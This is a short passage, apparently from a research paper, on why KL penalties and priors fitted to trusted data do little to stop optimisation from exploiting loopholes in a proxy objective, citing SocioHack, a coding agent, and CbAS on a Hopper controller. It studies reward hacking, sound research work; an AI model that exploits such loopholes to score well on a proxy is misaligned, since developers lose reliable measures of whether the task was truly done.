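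SocioHack's KL penalties also did little to stop the use of loopholes that the original model already used. The best setting for a restraint therefore depends on how common exploits are in the trusted data and how highly they rank on the proxy. Developers may not know either of these.

A model trained on data independent of the search can still guide it badly. Keeping a coding agent close to its pretrained model doesn't rule out tricks that the model learned in pretraining. A prior fitted only to reviewed programs would exclude more of these tricks, if the reviewers had noticed them. But it would also have fewer examples to learn from, and CbAS's failure on the Hopper controller suggests that this can be a serious problem.
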